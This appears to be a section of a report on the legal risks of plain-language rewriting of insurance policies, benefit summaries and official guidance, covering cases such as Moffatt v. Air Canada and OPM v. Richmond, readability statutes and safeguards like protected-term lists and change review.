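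Unclear words can also stop a court from applying clear words in the same clause. In 2017, a kitchen fire destroyed the home of a man in British Columbia who was growing 25 marijuana plants under a government licence. His policy excluded homes used to grow marijuana "or any other substance" listed in certain drug regulations, which it cited incorrectly. The trial judge thought the part about marijuana was clear enough to apply by itself. Segal, Barber and Starnes (2025), in *Clear Policy Language Matters*, report that the appeal court disagreed. It held that an average person applying for insurance would not divide the clause into separate parts, and interpreted the whole exclusion against the insurer.

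Keeping jargon is not always safer than simplifying it. The Property Insurance Coverage Law blog post *Insurance Policies Should Be Easy to Read* describes a case in which an insurer used the undefined word "nil" to mean "no cover". The court ruled for the policyholder.

The rule does not help a policyholder when the new wording is clear, as Straub found when his policy excluded any "vehicle" he owned. Clear wording can also hurt the insurer. Zalma (2023), in *Ambiguous Language Forces Insurer to Pay Losses It Didn't Intend to Cover*, describes a Michigan case in which an insurer owed millions of dollars because its policy gave a village coverage the insurer had not meant to sell.

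### Explanations beside the original

The Department of Health and Human Services' *Summary of benefits and coverage and uniform glossary* (2020) requires American health insurers to give customers a free written summary of their benefits. The Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), the federal agency that publishes the standard forms, also provides a glossary. CMS's *Summary of Benefits & Coverage & Uniform Glossary* lists the intended audience as the 180 million Americans with private insurance.

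CMS's *Glossary of Health Coverage and Medical Terms* (2024) explains legal and medical terms without replacing them. For "deductible", it gives the example of Jane, who pays the full $125 for an office visit until she has spent $1,500 in the year. After that she pays $25 and her plan pays $100. The glossary also warns that a policy may use some terms differently and that "in any case, the policy or plan governs".

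A clause that sets which version prevails stops loose wording in an explanation from changing the contract. The glossary describes emergency care as treatment in a hospital emergency room or another place that treats emergencies. If a policy covered only hospital emergency rooms, a patient who went elsewhere could not use the glossary to claim under the policy.

In *CIGNA v. Amara*, the Supreme Court reached a similar result by interpreting the pensions statute. According to SCOTUSblog, CIGNA had in 1998 replaced an annuity based on salary and length of service with a lump sum that grew with interest. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine's note *Supreme Court Says SPD Terms Not Enforceable As Plan Terms* (2011) gives two of the Court's reasons for not treating the summary as part of the plan: an employer acts in one role when it sets a plan's terms and in another when it gives information about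 them, and summaries would no longer be simple if they were binding.

The second reason is stronger, because a lawyer who knew a court would enforce every word of a summary would put every exception into it. But the Court suggested that a judge might still correct the plan to match what the company had told its employees, hold the company to its statements, or order it to compensate them for their losses. A prevailing-version clause therefore settles what the contract requires, but the company may still have to pay for misleading people.

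Under Article 13 of the *BayBGG*, Bavaria's disability equality law, public authorities should explain notices, contracts and forms in simple words to disabled people who need and request this. If that is not enough, they should use "especially easy" language, at no extra cost to the person. Because the article provides only for an explanation, the original presumably remains the operative text, though the article does not expressly make the easy version non-binding. Some other German rules create a binding right to an explanation, according to *Barrierefreie Kommunikation* by the Deutsches Institut für Menschenrechte.

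### Moffatt v. Air Canada

Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in Ontario on 11 November 2022. That day, Moffatt visited Air Canada's website to book a flight from Vancouver to Toronto and asked its chatbot about bereavement fares, which are cheaper tickets for people travelling because of a death in the family. The chatbot answered that someone who had "already travelled" could get the reduced fare by applying within 90 days of the ticket's issue. The answer linked to a page with the opposite rule, that Air Canada did not consider requests made after the journey.

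Moffatt bought two one-way tickets, for CA$794.98 and CA$845.38. An Air Canada employee had said by phone that the reduced fare would be about $380 each way, but there was no evidence that the two had discussed applying for it after the trip. Moffatt asked for a partial refund on 17 November. In February 2023, another employee admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words" but pointed to the link. The airline offered a $200 coupon, which Moffatt did not accept.

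In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), the Civil Resolution Tribunal, which hears small claims in British Columbia, treated the dispute as a case of negligent misrepresentation. To win such a case, a customer has to show that the company owed her a duty of care and carelessly told her something untrue or misleading, that she reasonably relied on it, and that she lost money as a result.

Air Canada argued that it was not liable for information from its agents, including a chatbot. The tribunal member, Christopher Rivers, called this "a remarkable submission" because it implied that the chatbot was a separate legal entity. He held that the chatbot was just part of the website and that the airline was responsible for everything on it. He found Moffatt's reliance on the chatbot reasonable because Air Canada had not explained why customers should trust the linked page over the chatbot, or why they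 should have to check one against the other.

The airline also argued that its contract terms protected it, but this defence failed because the airline did not give the tribunal a copy of them. Rivers awarded $650.88 in damages for the difference between what Moffatt had paid and what the reduced tickets would have cost with taxes and charges. (The amounts listed in the decision come to $670.88.) With interest and tribunal fees, Air Canada had to pay $812.02.

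In a message to other law academics, Hedley (2024) called *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, 2024 BCCRT 149, a low-level decision with a rather superficial analysis. A company that produced its contract might do better than Air Canada did, because the tribunal never decided whether a suitable term would have protected the airline.

The chatbot misstated a rule about when to apply, which is a bigger mistake than choosing a poor synonym, but the same reasoning could extend to synonyms. Suppose a home insurer's chatbot tells a customer that her policy covers damage to her fence by any "vehicle", when the policy says "automobile", and a cyclist then wrecks the fence. She would have to show that the wrong answer left her worse off, for example because she turned down another policy that covered bicycles. If no insurer sold that cover, a correct answer would not have helped her. If the policy itself had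 said "vehicle", she could claim without proving that she had read it.

### Wrong answers from a government

Charles Richmond, a former Navy welder with impaired eyesight, received a federal disability annuity and drove a school bus part-time. Under the old rule, he would lose the annuity if he earned at least 80 per cent of his former job's pay in two successive years. In 1982, Congress reduced this to one year. When Richmond asked a Navy personnel office in 1986 how much overtime he could work, a specialist told him the old rule and gave him an outdated form. He earned too much that year and lost six months of payments, worth $3,993.

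In *Office of Personnel Management v. Richmond* (1990), a majority of the U.S. Supreme Court held that wrong advice from the government could not entitle a claimant to money that the statute denied him, because the Constitution allows payments from the Treasury only as Congress authorises. The Court also feared that the government would give the public less free information if it had to pay for such mistakes. The Court left open whether wrong advice could ever bind the government in other kinds of cases.

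This rule matters more as agencies automate their advice. The Internal Revenue Service (IRS), the American tax authority, has several online tools that answer taxpayers' questions. One is the EITC Assistant, which tells people whether they qualify for a tax credit for low-income workers and estimates the amount (Cauble, 2026).

In *Simplexity*, Blank and Osofsky (2025) use the title word for official explanations that make the law look simple without mentioning its complexity or simplifying the law itself. They studied automated guidance across the federal government from 2019 to 2023. Cauble (2025) repeats one of their examples, in which an IRS tool told a hypothetical taxpayer that the cost of a home health aide was not deductible. That answer was arguably wrong in the taxpayer's unusual circumstances. Blank and Osofsky suspect that the IRS prefers answers that are right for most people,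 even if some people get wrong ones.

The tools can also err in the taxpayer's favour. In an example on Notice & Comment, a blog on regulation, a graduate concludes from an IRS tool that the cost of a business degree is deductible when it is not. Relying on the tool does not entitle the graduate to the deduction. Procedurally Taxing notes that people may trust such a tool more than a leaflet because its answers seem tailored to them. According to the University of Miami's *Simplexity* (2016), taxpayers with good advisers can reject an answer that wrongly favours the government, while others are likely to follow it.

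### Readability laws

Many American states require insurance policies to be readable. Under section 3102 of New York's Insurance Law, in the New York State Senate's *Requirements for the use of readable and understandable insurance policies* (2014), insurers must use words with everyday meanings "wherever practicable". A policy must also score at least 45 on the Flesch reading ease test:

score = 206.835 − 1.015 × (words / sentences) − 84.6 × (syllables / words)

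Short sentences and short words raise the score. Section 627.4145 of Florida's statutes, *Readable language in insurance policies* (Florida Senate, 2023), sets the same minimum. Arizona's minimum is 40, according to *Readability Requirements* (2025), a chart by the National Association of Insurance Commissioners (NAIC).

On its own, this formula would give a higher score for a shorter word even if it were a bad synonym. The sentence "We do not pay for injury sustained while occupying any automobile that a relative owns" has 15 words and 27 syllables and scores 39. Changing "automobile" to "car" raises the score to 56, although the change could narrow the exclusion.

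Both states avoid much of this problem by letting insurers exclude medical terms and words defined in the policy from the calculation. The insurer has to identify the words and certify in writing that they qualify. If the policy defines "automobile", the sentence scores 54 with that word excluded, so the insurer gains almost nothing from the swap. The exemption does not cover undefined terms of art, but an insurer can solve this by defining them.

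The benefit to readers is less clear. Rossmiller (2008), writing in a magazine for Oregon defence lawyers, found little evidence that such laws had helped customers understand their policies, or even led customers to read them. In a 2007 survey he cites, more than six in ten Americans wrongly believed that home insurance covered damage from backed-up sewers and drains. This is weak evidence about the laws, because someone who has not read a policy cannot benefit from clearer wording. The experiments on plain wording had people read a text, but few customers read their policies.

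### What a text is for

Zimina-Poirot, Gledhill and Bouyé argue in *Towards Clear, Simple, and Inclusive Legal Language* (*International Journal of Language & Law*, 2025) that current tools lack the "functional awareness" of human revisers. A reviser considers what a text has to do for its readers as well as what it means.

Their main example comes from Britain's Equality Act 2010, which allows people to treat others differently because of age if this is "a proportionate means of achieving a legitimate aim". ChatGPT wrote that the person must prove they had a good reason and that their actions were fair and reasonable. The charity Citizens Advice wrote that the law allows different treatment if there is "a good enough reason", and gave the example of a doctor's practice offering free flu jabs only to people over 65.

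The charity's version is more useful to someone wondering whether to complain. But ChatGPT's is arguably closer to the statute, because it keeps the separate requirement about how the person acted and makes clear who has to prove it. Neither could safely replace the original. This comparison supports the argument that advice and operative text need different wording, but it does not show that software cannot learn the difference. ChatGPT might well have given an example if the prompt had asked for advice with one. The researchers give examples rather than measurements, and models have improved since.

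"Easy-to-Read" is a very simple style originally developed for people with cognitive impairments. One of its rules is "no lexical variation", which suits the way courts read legal texts. But Easy-to-Read writers also tend to use broader terms. In a campaign for a European disability card, they changed "Member States" of the European Union to "all countries in Europe", which includes non-members such as Norway and Switzerland. This does no harm in a campaign leaflet, but in a law it would change who has to accept the card.

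People can also lose their rights when they cannot understand a text. *Leichte Sprache in der Verwaltung*, a guide to easy language from the Sozialministerium of the German state of Baden-Württemberg, points out that only people who know their rights can claim them. For many readers, an imperfect explanation may be the only version they can use without help.

Some German officials resist plain notices because they believe a notice must repeat the statute word for word to survive in court. A commentator on a motion before the Schleswig-Holstein state parliament firmly rejected this, because a notice applies the statute to a particular case. This is a good reason to simplify notices more boldly than statutes, since a letter telling one person to pay €90 by 1 March does not have to cover unforeseen facts.

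### Safeguards

A list of protected terms stops an editor or a program from replacing terms of art and defined terms. The readability laws and the federal rulemakers' "sacred phrases" both take this approach. Hard words remain, however, and someone has to compile a list for each kind of document and jurisdiction. The evidence comes from drafting practice, not experiments. Rossmiller reports that State Farm's drafters tried writing a clause about losses with several causes in everyday language but found it too imprecise. He adds that insurers value wording that courts have already interpreted, even unfavourably, because they can set premiums to match. A list will still miss ordinary-looking words such as "offer" unless a lawyer thinks to include them.

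Keeping a legal term and explaining it preserves the legal meaning that a replacement could lose, and still helps the reader. However, it makes the text longer, and the explanation can be wrong. One tool that Zimina-Poirot and colleagues examined explained "underlie" in a sense that did not fit the sentence. In a contract, a court might also treat a loose explanation as a definition, so the drafter should state which wording prevails. Kimble's survey is the evidence that readers prefer this approach, but it does not show how much better they understand their rights.

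*SimplifyMyText* (Färber, Aghdam and colleagues, 2025) describes a tool that shows synonyms or a definition when a user clicks on a word. The researchers tested the tool's output on Wikipedia sentences using overlap and readability scores, which could not show whether a synonym was legally safe.

Giving the system the whole document and its definitions prevents it from treating a defined word as an ordinary one. This requires little beyond longer prompts and has the best evidence of any safeguard here, from Wu and Xiao's experiments on contract questions, though the gain was modest. The document also does not contain meanings that come only from court decisions, such as the usual American reading of "automobile".

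Uniform replacement prevents a stray synonym, like "machinery" in the dairy's contract, from suggesting a distinction that nobody intended. A simple search can check for uniformity, and the only real drawback is repetitive prose. Cases such as MacLean's, where a change of wording decided the result, support the practice. It does not help when the new word covers more or less than the old one.

Flagging each changed word for a lawyer can catch that error. A program can quickly list every difference between two texts, and the list has to include deletions as well as new words. Reviewing the list takes longer. If a rewritten policy has 200 changes and a lawyer spends three minutes on each, the review takes ten hours. The Michigan Bar Journal (2021) describes a rewrite of a complex insurance policy that went through multiple versions and approvals, with a spreadsheet to record changes and decisions.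 This shows that the method is workable, but not how many errors it catches. The review of Rule 56 shows that lawyers can miss an important change, so each flagged word also needs testing on borderline facts.

Linking to the operative text takes little effort and lets a careful reader check the explanation, but the evidence that it protects people is poor. In *Moffatt*, the airline's chatbot linked to the correct rule, but the link neither prevented the mistake nor saved the airline from paying. Linking each statement to the exact clause behind it would probably work better than one link to a long document. Blank and Osofsky (2021), in *The Inequity of Informal Guidance*, also consider adding warnings, such as a note in a tax leaflet wherever it leaves out an exception, though too many warnings would make the leaflet as hard to read as the law.

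They also consider changing the rules on when taxpayers can rely on official explanations. This could move some of the loss from the reader to the government that wrote the explanations, though it would not make them more accurate. But, as the Supreme Court worried in Richmond's case, an agency that had to pay for its mistakes might explain less.
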